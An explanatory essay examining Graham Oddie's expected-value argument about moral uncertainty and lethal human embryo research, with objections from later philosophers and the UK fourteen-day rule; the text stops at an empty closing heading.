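# Graham Oddie's Argument on Moral Uncertainty and Human Embryo Experimentation

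## Embryo research and doubt about what an embryo is worth

In 1994 the philosopher Graham Oddie, in *Moral uncertainty and human embryo experimentation*, asked what people may do to human embryos if they do not know how much an embryo matters morally. He did not try to settle how much it matters. He argued that people in doubt should multiply the evil an experiment might be by the chance that the experiment really is evil, then weigh the result against the good it would bring. He concluded that this makes most embryo research hard to justify, because someone who is seriously unsure about embryos would need a benefit of the same order as would justify comparable experiments on people who had not consented. Oddie allows that an act may be right and yet unjustified, given the agent's evidence.

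Oddie's chapter came out in March 1994 in *Medicine and Moral Reasoning* (pages 144–161), a collection edited by K. W. M. Fulford, Grant Gillett and Janet Martin Soskice on the theory behind medical ethics. Only about half of the chapter concerns embryos. In the rest, Oddie develops a general method for people who are unsure what is valuable. He tries it out on embryo research.

### Moral status, moral weight and persons

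A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Someone who kicks a stray dog does something bad to the dog itself, whereas someone who smashes a parked car wrongs the car's owner. Moral status doesn't settle how much a being matters, so Oddie also uses the idea of moral weight. A being's moral weight is how bad it is, in itself, to kill that being in an experiment without its consent, as a fraction of how bad it is to do the same to a person. A weight of 1 means that the being matters as much as a person does, and a weight of 0 means that it does not matter for its own sake. The words "in itself" exclude side effects, such as the grief of parents or the usefulness of what the experimenters learn.

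In ordinary English, "person" means a human being, but philosophers who write about embryos distinguish the two. An embryo is biologically human. Whether it is also a person, a being of the kind that an ordinary adult is, depends on what makes something a person, and accounts of that differ. The philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki (2014) explains in *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation* that the Catholic tradition uses Boethius's definition of a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. Oddie relies only on the near-universal judgement that killing unwilling persons in experiments is extremely bad, so he does not need a definition. He also points out that an embryo might have the moral weight of a person without being one.

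Oddie's chapter aims to show that we can say which embryo experiments are acceptable without first establishing how much an embryo matters morally. This seems impossible because different moral weights call for different limits on research. If embryos matter about as much as persons do, researchers may do very little to them. If they matter no more than other small clusters of cells, the main reason for care is the person an embryo may later develop into. If their moral weight is somewhere in between, other limits would be appropriate.

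### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

A hunter who sees something move in the trees and cannot tell whether it is a deer or a person faces factual uncertainty. The hunter knows that shooting a person would be terrible, but not whether a person is there. Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is valuable or right, and it can remain even when all the facts are known. An embryologist may know an embryo's age, the number of its cells and everything about its genes, and still not know how bad it is to destroy it. Żuradzki takes another example from Peter Singer, in which someone is unsure whether it is wrong to kill a pig for food. Singer's advice was to give the pig the benefit of the doubt, because a preference for meat over a vegetarian dish matters little compared with a possible serious wrong.

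David Martin Shaw, whose discussion of the hunter Żuradzki examines, thought the comparison with embryos misleading because the hunter can walk over and look, while no amount of looking will reveal an embryo's moral status. Żuradzki replies that whether the hunter was right to shoot depends on the evidence at the time, so the possibility of checking afterwards makes no difference. This seems right, but a hunter who can check before shooting ought to do so, and people in doubt about embryos don't have that option.

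Expected value is a standard tool for dealing with doubts about facts. It is the average of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a traveller can buy a ticket for one particular train, or pay £15 more for a ticket that is good on any train. If she buys the cheaper ticket and her meeting overruns, she will have to spend £100 on a new one. She puts the chance of that at one in four. The expected extra cost of the cheaper ticket is then £25, a quarter of £100, so she does better to pay the £15. If the chance were one in twenty, the expected extra cost would be only £5, and she should buy the cheaper ticket. The two choices break even at a chance of 15 per cent.

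Oddie extends this method to uncertainty about values. When we don't know how bad an outcome is, we list the possibilities, give each a probability, and take the average, just as we do when we don't know which outcome will occur. The traveller's calculation is easy because both sides are in pounds. Oddie has to make the large assumption that medical benefits and the wrong of killing can also be measured on one scale.

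### The Warnock Report and the fourteen-day limit

The argument has a British setting. In 1978 Louise Brown became the first child born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF, fertilising an egg outside the body), and her birth set off a public debate about what doctors and scientists could now do with embryos. In July 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The government published the committee's report on 18 July 1984, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament.

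Warnock's committee took a middle position. Oddie quotes its view that "embryo research should not be totally prohibited", because medical progress depended on it, but that nobody should use embryos frivolously or unnecessarily. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Revisiting the Warnock Report*, the committee also wanted the law to recognise the embryo's "special status". It recommended that no embryo used in research should develop beyond fourteen days.

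Believing that embryos have an intermediate moral status is different from being unsure what their status is, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who holds that embryos matter less than people and more than tissue may be confident in that view. Oddie is writing for people who are not confident of any answer and would not be astonished to learn that the true weight was 0 or 1.

Researchers cannot know in advance how an experiment will affect an embryo's development, and even a small intervention might do great harm to the person who would grow from it. There is therefore wide agreement that embryos used in experiments should not grow into people. But if no such embryo may live past the fourteenth day, every experiment on an embryo ends in its death. This consequence of the time limit shapes the whole argument, because asking whether embryo experiments are permissible then means asking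 whether lethal ones are. Oddie calls an experiment lethal if it kills its subject and the experimenters either intended the death or reasonably expected it. A rule that protects future people thus makes the research look worse to anyone who suspects that the embryo already matters.

The fourteen-day limit is still the law in 2026. According to the HFEA, the British regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 requires research on an embryo to stop at fourteen days or when the primitive streak (the first trace of the body's axis) appears, whichever comes sooner. The HFEA has recommended a longer limit, but only Parliament can change it. In June 2026 Baroness Blake, speaking for the government, told the House of Lords that ministers could not pursue reform of the Act in the current session (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

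### Why the doubt may be here to stay

Oddie's method is useful only if people are in doubt about the embryo's moral status. To show that they are, he relies on Roger Wertheimer. "Understanding the abortion argument" (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 1971) held that the prospects for a satisfactory, rational settlement of the question were poor, and in Oddie's judgement two decades of further debate had proved Wertheimer right. Philosophers had learned to distinguish human beings from persons, had shown fairly convincingly that purely biological features are not morally relevant, and had a clearer view of what might follow from an embryo's potential to become a person, but they were nowhere near agreement on its status.

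Wertheimer was writing about abortion, and a view on abortion does not simply carry over to research. A woman's rights over her own body are central to the abortion debate, but they are normally not at stake in research on an embryo in a laboratory dish, which is outside any woman's body. The unsolved problem of moral status arises in both debates.

More biology seems unlikely to settle what an embryo is worth, and some findings have made the question harder. An early embryo can split into twins, and two embryos can fuse and grow into a single, often healthy, adult. Both facts make it awkward to claim that the same individual has existed since fertilisation. Żuradzki adds that some 50 to 80 per cent of embryos die naturally within hours or days of conception, yet people who credit embryos with full moral status do not call for research programmes to save them. This is a fair reason to doubt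 how firmly they hold that view, but it is weaker evidence about the embryo's moral status, since a high death rate among infants would not show that infants matter less.

The second part of Wertheimer's claim, as Oddie uses it, is that the ignorance comes from the nature of the problem and not from any failure to look hard enough. Oddie needs this because his method covers only people who are not at fault for their ignorance. It would not help a researcher who knew they could settle the question with a little more effort.

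Even so, people can disagree about a moral question while every one of them is certain, as Żuradzki observes in criticising a different writer, so Wertheimer's claim gives Oddie less support than it may seem to. A committed opponent of embryo research and a committed defender might both say that they have no doubt. Oddie expects this and declines to argue with them. He takes Wertheimer's claim as a premise to see what follows from it, and writes for the probably large group of readers who are reluctant to accept the full consequences of either view.

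### Older arguments from doubt

Others had argued from doubt before Oddie. In 1974 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office responsible for Catholic teaching, issued a *Declaration on Procured Abortion*. The Congregation expressly left aside the question of when a human being receives a soul, on which Catholic authors disagreed. Some put the moment at conception and others no earlier than the embryo's implantation in the womb. But the Congregation was certain that even if someone doubts whether the embryo is already a person, "it is objectively a grave sin to dare to risk murder" (quoted by Żuradzki).

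The example of the hunter in the trees comes from the same tradition. Catholic moral theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries distinguished a doubt of fact, such as the hunter's, from a doubt of law, in which a person is unsure whether a moral rule is in force. A person in doubt about a fact had to take the safer course. Probabilism, the dominant doctrine for doubts of law, let a person set the rule aside if a "probable" opinion, meaning one with respectable authorities behind it, favoured liberty, even when the contrary opinion was more probable. The Congregation treated doubt about embryos as a doubt of fact. Carol Tauer, whose work Żuradzki discusses, classed it as a theoretical doubt, equivalent to a doubt of law, and on her classification the same uncertainty could leave people free to act.

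In "By whom begot", a short article in the magazine *Quadrant*, Lachlan Chipman made much the same argument as the Congregation, but about IVF. In a passage that Oddie quotes, he wrote that killing people whose lives might be saved is so abhorrent that "even a remote chance" of causing it makes conduct unacceptable.

Both arguments rely on safety first, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however improbable that outcome is. The traveller who followed it would pay the extra £15 every time, even if her meetings overran only once in a thousand years. A hunter who followed it could never shoot because, as Żuradzki points out, he cannot rule out that a rival has put a hallucinogen in his morning coffee. Oddie thinks that anyone who applied the rule thoroughly would find life intolerable. He writes that there may be a very remote chance that potatoes have the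 same moral weight as persons, but that this should not stop anyone from eating chips.

Żuradzki instead reconstructs the Vatican's reasoning as an expected-value calculation in which the wrong of killing a person is so great, perhaps infinite, that it outweighs everything else, however small its probability. But if the wrong is infinite, the problem with the potatoes returns, because any chance multiplied by an infinite evil is still an infinite evil. Oddie replaces safety first with expected value and treats the evil as finite, so a remote chance of a terrible wrong counts for little, while a substantial chance counts for a great deal.

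## What is right and what is justified when values are uncertain

Oddie builds his method from three cases. Two involve a sick child and uncertainty about what certain drugs will do, and the third involves a sick monkey and uncertainty about how much its life is worth. Oddie thinks the same arithmetic applies to all three. If so, someone unsure how bad it is to destroy an embryo can reason the same way as a parent unsure what a medicine will do.

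### A cure that works by chance

In case 1, a child is seriously ill but not dying. Drug A is certain to cure him partially. Drug B's effect depends on chance events among molecules, and it has a 2/3 chance of curing him completely and a 1/3 chance of killing him. Oddie stipulates that these are real physical chances, so the parent could not find out beforehand, even with unlimited research, whether drug B would cure or kill him.

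To compare the drugs, Oddie sets the value of the child's death at 0 and the value of a complete cure at c. The choice of zero doesn't matter, because only differences in value affect which option is better. A partial cure is worth rc, where r, between 0 and 1, measures how close it comes to a complete cure. A partial cure is much closer to full health than to death, so r is near 1. Drug A, the sure partial cure, is worth rc, while drug B is worth 2/3 × c + 1/3 × 0, or 2c/3. Drug A is better if r is greater than 2/3.

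Safety first would also choose drug A, but it would go on choosing A however small the risk of death became. Expected value allows the parent to take the risk once the chance of a complete cure is greater than r. If r were 0.95, drug B would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time. (Oddie states this condition backwards at one point, but his meaning is clear from the argument around it.)

Oddie takes the real value of an act to be its expected value, worked out from the real chances and real values of its possible outcomes. Traditional consequentialism instead values an act by how much good it would actually produce, but sometimes there is no fact about that. If the parent gives drug A, there is no fact about what drug B would have done, since it might have cured the child or killed him. On Oddie's view, a parent who gives drug B and cures the child has still done the wrong thing.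 This seems acceptable, since most people would say that the parent had been reckless and lucky.

### A parent who does not know which drug kills

Case 2 replaces drug B with drugs C and D. One would certainly cure the child completely, and the other would certainly kill him. C is in fact the cure, but the parent does not know this. Their evidence makes them 2/3 confident that the cure is C and 1/3 confident that it is D.

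Because the parent does not know the real chances, Oddie advises using the best available substitute, the parent's own degrees of confidence. Combining these with the real values of the outcomes gives the estimated value of each drug.

| Drug | Real value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| A, the partial cure | rc | rc |
| C, in fact the complete cure | c | 2c/3 |
| D, in fact the killer | 0 | c/3 |

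Drug C is the right one to give because it has the highest real value. But drug A has the highest estimated value, again provided that r is greater than 2/3, so A is the drug the parent is justified in giving. A parent who gave C would do the right thing but would deserve blame for giving it.

The parent also knows that A is not the right drug, because either C or D must be better. A rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be right would therefore recommend C, despite a one in three risk of killing a child whose illness is not fatal. Frank Jackson made the same point in 1991 with a doctor, Jill, who is treating a minor skin complaint and has two drugs that are each equally likely to cure the patient or kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* values the patient's death at −100, a complete cure at 100 and a partial cure at 90. Each risky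 drug then has an expected value of 0, compared with 90 for the safe drug, which gives a partial cure. On Oddie's scale, these figures make r equal to 0.95.

Oddie traces his account of estimated value to Jackson's "A probabilistic approach to moral responsibility" (1986). He refers readers to "An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Value" (1992), which he wrote with Peter Menzies, for a full defence.

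Some philosophers would rather not call an act right if nobody in the agent's position should do it. Elinor Mason (2013) defends prospectivism, the view that the right act is the one with the best prospects given the agent's position. She describes the view that the right act is the best one, but that people should sometimes do what is wrong, as "prospectivism with awkward terminology". The complaint is fair, but it is only about wording, since Mason and Oddie agree that the parent should give drug A. Oddie's conclusion about embryos also concerns what researchers are justified in doing.

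### The monkey and its possible values

In case 3, a pet monkey is seriously ill. Drug E will cure it but leave it with some pain and discomfort for the rest of its life. Drug F will kill it painlessly. The owner knows all this but is unsure which drug is better, because they do not know how bad it is to kill a monkey. They think there is a 2/3 probability that it is as bad as killing a human infant, and a 1/3 probability that it is no worse than killing a cockroach.

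The owner cannot combine their probabilities with the real values, as the parent did, because they are unsure what those values are. Oddie therefore treats one outcome of unknown value as if it were several possible outcomes of known value. The owner counts the monkey's death as two possibilities, one in which it matters as much as an infant's death and one in which it matters as much as a cockroach's. Oddie calls these value possibilities, and the owner averages over them as the parent did over death and cure.

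Oddie doesn't finish the sum, but it can be done with illustrative numbers. Suppose that the monkey's future pain counts for 10 on either view, and that killing it counts for 100 if it matters like an infant and almost nothing if it matters like a cockroach. Keeping the monkey alive is then better by 90 on the first view and worse by 10 on the second. If the first view has a probability of 2/3, the average is 2/3 × 90 − 1/3 × 10, or about 57 in favour of keeping it alive. With these numbers, the owner would reach the same verdict at any probability above 10 per cent that the monkey matters like an infant.

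The same calculation can account for uncertainty about facts. If drug E worked only four times in five, and otherwise killed the monkey as painlessly as drug F, its advantage would fall to four-fifths of 57, or about 45.

Oddie admits that representing people's views about value by exact probabilities is an idealisation. He also allows that there may be no objective value, in which case the owner's question may have no answer. But he thinks that if there are truths about value, people must quite often be unsure of them through no fault of their own.

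### Does the method suit people who believe in duties?

Oddie thinks that talking about value does not assume consequentialism, and that people who judge acts by duties have the same problem with uncertainty. The parent in case 2 may be sure that it is wrong to kill and right to cure. But an act is a killing only if somebody dies, and the parent directly controls only which drug to give. The parent can therefore know their duties perfectly and still not know which act would be a killing.

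A believer in duties could reply that only intentions matter, since people presumably know their own. Oddie mentions this as one reading of Kant on the good will. But on this view a failed murder attempt would be just as bad as a successful one, and at least part of what is wrong with killing someone is that the person dies.

Oddie himself proposes counting whatever matters morally according to a theory as part of an act's value. That can include the agent's intentions, the virtues the act displays and the kind of person the agent becomes by doing it. He had worked on the mathematics of this with Peter Milne in *Act and value* (1991). According to the philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, they proved that almost any moral theory has a matching scale of value. The theory must sort acts into a finite number of categories, such as obligatory and wicked, and rank those categories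 at least partially. On the matching scale, an act in a higher category never has a lower expected value than an act in a lower one.

Hedden thinks this is less useful than it sounds. Many people believe it is good to give $1,000 to charity but also permissible to keep the money. If a scale of value ranks giving above keeping, anyone who must choose the act with the highest value is required to give. If it ranks them equally, it fails to capture the belief that giving is better. This limits Oddie's claim that his framework suits an extremely broad range of theories. The problem matters less when the question is whether an act is seriously wrong, since a scale can represent that easily enough.

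### Ignorance that does not excuse

Oddie's proviso requires that ignorance be blameless, and he considers a person culpably ignorant if they could have obtained more accurate beliefs relevant to the decision and knew that they could. If the parent in case 2 knew that calling a pharmacist would identify the cure but didn't call, they cannot defend giving drug A by saying that they did not know.

Oddie admits that the proviso may make his account circular. He wants to explain what people are justified in doing, but now he first has to say what they are justified in believing. Finding things out is itself an action that takes time and money, so whether someone ought to have looked further seems to be partly a question about justified action. Oddie says a full account would have to show that the circle is harmless. He relies instead on an intuitive grasp of culpable ignorance, which is good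 enough for the cases of the parent and the pharmacist.

Andrew Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, writes that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi because he was very confident of the moral view behind his crimes. But such a man may have no idea that he could have obtained better beliefs, and then he is not culpably ignorant by Oddie's definition. As another safeguard, Oddie requires people to be "rationally justified" in their estimates of value. Sepielli similarly wants probabilities of moral claims that do not depend on what anyone happens to believe, and Mason ties right action to reasonable beliefs, reasonable estimates of probability and a reasonable understanding of value. If we read Oddie's requirement this way, a researcher cannot make an experiment acceptable by deciding, without good grounds, that embryos almost certainly do not matter.

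### Is moral doubt like factual doubt?

The step from the sick child to the sick monkey is the most contested part of the method. Hedden accepts that doubts about ordinary facts affect what a person ought to do, but tentatively denies that doubts about fundamental moral facts do, in any sense of "ought" that matters to moral theory. On this view, the parent ought to give drug A, but the monkey's owner ought to do whatever the true moral theory recommends, even if they have no idea which theory that is. If Hedden is right, Oddie's argument about embryos fails, because whether researchers ought to experiment would depend on how much embryos really matter, regardless of the probabilities anyone assigns.

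Hedden begins with someone who gives a friend rat poison, reasonably believing the pills are painkillers. The person had no way of knowing otherwise, could not have followed the advice "don't give him poison", and is not to blame. These are the reasons to want an "ought" that takes factual ignorance into account, but Hedden doubts that any of them applies to moral ignorance.

Hedden suggests that basic moral truths may be a priori, so that anyone could in principle discover them by thought alone. But the same is true of mathematics. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, consider a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The answer is necessarily yes or necessarily no, and anyone could work it out. Someone who hasn't done so should still treat the chance as one in ten and pay up to 10 cents for the bet. This seems a good answer to Hedden, since knowing that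 they could in principle have found the truth is little help to someone who must decide today.

On guidance, he argues that good people care about their friends, honesty and justice, whereas people who hedge against moral uncertainty care about avoiding wrongdoing as such, which he regards as a kind of fetish. That seems unfair to the monkey's owner, who is worried about doing something terrible to the monkey.

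Hedden uses Elizabeth Harman's example of protesters who yell at women outside abortion clinics. Suppose that abortion is permissible, and that some of the protesters formed their beliefs without carelessness. Those protesters still seem blameworthy for the distress they cause. Hedden grants that milder cases are less clear, but adds that an excuse is not a justification. A brutal childhood may partly excuse a man's violence, but there is no sense in which he ought to have been violent. This is Hedden's best point, and it would be a serious problem for an argument that people are justified because they are blameless, but Oddie argues from what is justified to who deserves blame.

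MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also give a more direct argument for treating the two kinds of doubt alike. Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell why she is unsure. She may not know enough about what chickens can experience, which is a factual matter, or she may not know what it takes to be a person, which is a moral one. If only factual doubt counts, Sophie ought not to eat the chicken when her doubt is factual, but perhaps may eat it when her doubt is moral. It could then be worth considerable effort for her to find out which kind of doubt she has before deciding. MacAskill and colleagues rightly call this bizarre.

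The example works best where factual and moral doubt are mixed, as they often are with animals. Doubt about early embryos is much more purely moral, so someone could accept the point about chickens and still resist it for embryos. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be arbitrary to single out moral claims. People can be unsure about biology or mathematics, and nobody thinks each needs a different rule. Field's *Recklessness and Uncertainty* also defends the parallel, using cases like Jackson's to explain away the apparent differences between factual and moral doubt.

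The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further argument, from Podgorski (2020), that on views like Hedden's, an agent sometimes ought to do something she knows to be morally worse than an alternative. This can happen when her moral and factual beliefs are linked. Suppose, to invent a case, that a woman wants to pull down an old shed. She is sure that her neighbour, who knows whether monkeys matter morally, has shut one inside if they do not matter and left the shed empty if they do. She thinks the two equally likely. Either way she can safely pull the shed down, because it contains either no monkey or a monkey that does not matter. But suppose that monkeys do matter. On Hedden's view, what she ought to do depends on that truth and her 50 per cent belief that there is a monkey in the shed, so she ought to leave it standing, although she is certain that it would be better to pull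 it down. Hedden would have to accept that verdict or let the woman's moral beliefs back into the calculation.

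## The embryo argument, premise by premise

If moral doubt works like factual doubt, Oddie can treat an embryo as he treated the monkey, whose death might be very bad or might hardly matter. He begins with only two possibilities, that the embryo has the full moral weight of a person or that it has none.

Let g be the value of all the good an experiment would bring, and l the disvalue of lethally experimenting on a person who has not consented. That evil occurs only if scientists experiment and the embryo has the moral weight of a person. Not experimenting brings neither the good nor the evil, so its value is 0.

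| | Embryo has a person's moral weight | Embryo has no moral weight |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | g − l | g |
| Do not experiment | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the embryo has a person's moral weight, the estimated value of experimenting is p(g − l) + (1 − p)g, which simplifies to g − pl. Experimenting is therefore justified only if g is greater than pl, meaning that the good outweighs the possible evil multiplied by its probability.

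Oddie gives no figures, but suppose that g is 100 and l is 1,000. If p is 1/2, experimenting is worth 100 − 500, or −400. If p is 1/10, it breaks even, and if p is 1/20, it is worth 50. The break-even probability is g/l, so it falls as the evil grows relative to the good. Oddie thinks the evil is normally so much larger that experimenting would be worthwhile only if p were "vanishingly small", and p isn't that small for someone in serious doubt.

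Oddie can also make the point without assuming anything about the size of l. If someone puts p at 1/2 and thinks a guaranteed cure for leukaemia would justify lethal experiments on embryos, then for them g is more than half of l, so 2g is more than l. If a cure for AIDS is worth about as much as a cure for leukaemia, and having both is worth about twice as much as having one, the same person must accept that a guarantee of both cures would justify a programme of lethal experiments on unwilling people, which few defenders of embryo research would want to say.

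### Assumptions in favour of research

Oddie ignores the cost of the experiments. He also assumes that their benefits would keep their full value even if the research were a grave wrong, although people were indignant to learn that scientists were using data from the lethal experiments of the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele. His most generous assumption is that the experiments are certain to produce those benefits and that nothing else would.

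The benefits of real research are uncertain. In *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics asks how likely the benefits of longer embryo studies are, and whether scientists need live embryos to obtain them. If an experiment has a one in four chance of producing a good worth 100, its expected benefit is 25. With l at 1,000, the break-even probability falls from 1/10 to 1/40.

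The zero for not experimenting is harder to defend. Many research embryos are left over from fertility treatment, and clinics will discard them if nobody experiments on them, so it might seem that the experiment adds no evil. In a note about abortion, Oddie rejects the general principle that "a doomed organism is fair game for lethal experimenters". This is surely right about people, since doctors would not be entitled to experiment on a patient just because he had a day to live. But part of the reason is that the doctors would be overriding the patient's will, and an embryo has no will.

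### How much of the evil depends on being a person?

Oddie infers that l is very large from the way people react to lethal experiments on the unwilling. Some of the killing in the Second World War was wrong, but people judged Mengele's experiments to be far worse. Such experiments might yield valuable knowledge, yet funders do not support them and the public is outraged by them. Oddie explains this by arguing that people think the evil heavily outweighs any good they could expect. He allows for rare exceptions, such as a programme that was the only alternative to human extinction.

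Oddie also describes a 1963 case in which doctors injected chronically ill hospital patients with live cancer cells, without their informed consent, to test their immune response. The doctors had not submitted the programme for proper scrutiny, and it might never have come to light if a patient had not complained. Since none of the patients died as a result, much of the public outrage must have been about consent, which an embryo can neither give nor refuse.

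Fear and ruined plans raise the same difficulty. In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer lists several reasons against killing persons, including other people's fear of being next, the victim's desires and respect for autonomy. He argues that all of them depend on persons seeing themselves as having a past and a future, so none applies to a being that has never been able to do so. If reasons like these account for most of l, we may learn little about embryos from the horror people feel at Mengele's experiments.

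Oddie can answer this with the definition of moral weight. The quantity l is the evil of experimenting on a person, including everything that makes it evil. If an embryo lacks some of those features, its weight w is lower, but l stays the same. So he can keep the premise that l is very large.

This answer has a problem that Oddie does not discuss. It implies that if an embryo has a person's moral weight, killing it in a dish is as bad, in itself, as killing a terrified adult who is begging to be let go. Someone might be evenly divided over whether embryos have a right to life and still think it almost certainly false that the two killings are equally bad. Wertheimer was pessimistic about settling the embryo's moral status, but that doesn't show that this stronger claim has a probability anywhere near 1/2.

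Suppose that half the evil of a lethal experiment on an adult comes from the victim's fear and refusal. Someone evenly divided over the embryo's right to life would then give the evil of the embryo experiment an average weight of 1/4, halfway between 1/2 and 0. With g at 100 and l at 1,000, experimenting would still be the worse choice, but by 150 instead of 400.

The size of this reduction depends on what makes killing wrong. Jeff McMahan, in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, assumes that in most cases the wrongness of killing depends on how bad death is for the victim. Don Marquis, in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, holds that killing is wrong mainly because it takes away the experiences and activities that would have made up the victim's future. On Marquis's view, the absence of fear makes little difference, and an embryo that would otherwise have grown up may lose a great deal.

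The case of newborn babies also suggests that fear and refusal are not the main reasons lethal experiments are wrong. Babies have no plans and cannot refuse consent, but people would condemn lethal experiments on them at least as strongly as on adults. Still, it seems reasonable to consider experiments on fourteen-day embryos somewhat less wrong because, unlike babies, they cannot feel pain.

### What an agnostic should believe

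Oddie's second version of the argument allows the moral weight, w, to be anything from 0 to 1. The evil of the experiment is then wl, and the estimated value of experimenting is g − Ew × l, where Ew is the estimated moral weight, an average over the possible weights. The experiment is justified only if Ew is less than g/l. Someone who is certain that the weight is 1/2 therefore gets the same answer as someone evenly divided between 0 and 1.

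A pure agnostic has no idea where between 0 and 1 the weight lies. Oddie represents this by spreading belief evenly over that range, which makes Ew equal to 1/2. He relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains a well-known problem with this rule. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that a cube's side is no longer than half a foot. Spreading our belief evenly over the possible lengths gives 1/2. But cubes with sides of up to half a foot are also the cubes whose faces have an area of up to a quarter of a square foot, and spreading our belief evenly over the possible areas gives 1/4. Spreading it evenly over the possible volumes gives 1/8.

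Oddie does not consider how this affects moral weight. If the agnostic spreads belief evenly over the square of w, the average weight is 2/3, so the good would have to exceed two-thirds of l. If they spread it evenly over the square root of w, the average is 1/3, and the good would have to exceed only one-third of l. The agnostic claims to know nothing in either case.

Oddie could reply that w is the natural quantity to use because it directly measures how bad the experiment would be. But people are often unsure even of its order of magnitude. Someone who thinks that weights of 1, 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 are equally likely has an estimated weight of about 0.28. That estimate is still well above 1/10, so with g at 100 and l at 1,000 it would not justify the experiment.

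A more radical response is to deny that complete ignorance can be expressed as a probability. John Norton takes this view in *Problems for Probability*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics would instead use an imprecise probability, perhaps covering the whole range from 0 to 1. The value of experimenting would then lie anywhere between −900 and 100, and Oddie's test would be inconclusive. But people who have thought about embryos are seldom completely ignorant, because they have heard arguments on both sides and found some better than others.

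Oddie's third version is for people who think a low weight is more likely than a high one, though the arguments for a low weight are not conclusive. Their estimate of the weight is below 1/2, and he uses 1/10 as an example. He thinks this still creates a moral problem, because at 1/10, anyone who accepts lethal experiments on embryos for some good must also accept them on unwilling persons for a good ten times as great.

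| Estimated moral weight | Good needed for embryo experiments if l is 1,000 | How many times greater a good would justify experiments on persons |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | more than 500 | 2 |
| 1/10 | more than 100 | 10 |
| 1/100 | more than 10 | 100 |
| 1/1,000 | more than 1 | 1,000 |

Oddie says that the goods in the two cases must be comparable, but the table shows that they need only be within a factor of 1/Ew of each other. At an estimated weight of 1/2, "comparable" is a fair description. At 1/10, the goods already differ by an order of magnitude. At 1/1,000, a defender of embryo research need only agree that a thousand cures would justify what one cure would not, which is much less embarrassing than the case of the two cures.

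Oddie counts it as a merit of his account that, if estimated weight rises with age, experiments on older embryos and foetuses are harder to justify. By the same reasoning, experiments in the first fourteen days are the easiest to justify. Savulescu, Labude and colleagues (2022), in *Two kinds of embryo research*, call this gradualist view of moral status the most common one. They add that easy access to abortion and contraception in most Western liberal countries suggests a very low status for embryos. However, Oddie cites an argument by Poplawski and Gillett (1991) that the value of a human life as a whole must belong at least partly to each of its stages, including the earliest. A gradualist who accepted that argument could not set the early embryo's weight at almost nothing.

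### Could the evil be infinite?

Many people believe that persons have a right not to die in experiments, whatever the benefits. Oddie suggests in a note that his method can accommodate this view by making l so large that no feasible amount of good could outweigh it. In his remark about potatoes and chips, however, he assumes that a remote chance of a great evil counts for little.

These two claims are compatible as long as l is finite. Suppose the pleasure of a plate of chips is worth 0.01 and l is 1,000, so that eating the chips would be an evil of 1,000 if potatoes mattered as much as people. Then we may eat the chips if the probability that potatoes matter that much is below one in 100,000. If l were a billion, the probability would have to be below one in 100 billion. A larger l therefore strengthens the case against embryo research but also makes it harder to justify eating chips.

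If l were infinite, no probability would be small enough to permit the chips. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, explains that it does not help to use a number system in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole, because the half is still greater than anything finite. If someone also thinks that abandoning the research might be infinitely bad, ordinary arithmetic gives no answer.

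According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) and Black (2020) keep an absolute prohibition on killing while using only finite numbers. They cap the value of good consequences and give killing a disvalue greater than the cap. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives is never worth more than 100, however many lives there are, and killing an innocent person has a disvalue of 1,000. Killing someone for certain is then never permissible, but running a risk of up to 10 per cent may be.

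A ceiling would let Oddie keep both notes, but it would undermine his example of the two cures. Suppose the ceiling is 100, a cure for leukaemia is worth 80, and l is 150. Someone who puts p at 1/2 can accept embryo experiments for the cure, because 80 is more than half of 150, and still refuse to experiment on persons for any number of cures. But a second cure can then add no more than 20, although its patients matter just as much. Baker makes a similar objection to ceilings, following Bradley Monton, who argues that each additional person's well-being counts as much as that of the people already included.

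### Embryos that are allowed to live

A defender of research might blame the whole difficulty on the Warnock committee's time limit, since the experiments would not be lethal if scientists gave research embryos a reasonable chance to grow up. Oddie replies that an experiment is worth doing only if nobody knows in advance what it will do to the embryo. Such an experiment therefore puts at risk the person who would grow from the embryo, and that person has not consented. Whatever the embryo's status, only goods that would justify similarly risky experiments on other non-consenting persons could justify the experiment.

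Savulescu and colleagues agree about embryos that doctors may implant, and think altering one calls for the same care as altering an infant. But they think research on embryos that nobody will implant needs much less scrutiny, because it will never directly affect a sentient person. This won't reassure Oddie's agnostic, who worries about the embryo itself.

Oddie's reply is convincing for drastic interventions such as changing an embryo's genes, but it is too sweeping. Researchers can be unsure what an experiment will show without expecting it to do harm. A clinic may not know which of two established culture fluids leads to more births, but still have good reason to think both are safe. The reply also doesn't cover the time-lapse imaging described by Savulescu and colleagues, which records embryos without disturbing them. Oddie would call that observation, because he defines an experiment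 as forcing its subject into a state it might not otherwise enter.

Lethal research may also make later, non-lethal work safer. *Designing Preclinical Studies in Germline Gene Editing* (2019) sets out the argument that going straight from animal studies to implanting edited embryos would expose the people born from them to unacceptable risks. If so, protecting those people is a good that lethal embryo research can bring, and it belongs in g.

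### The burden of proof

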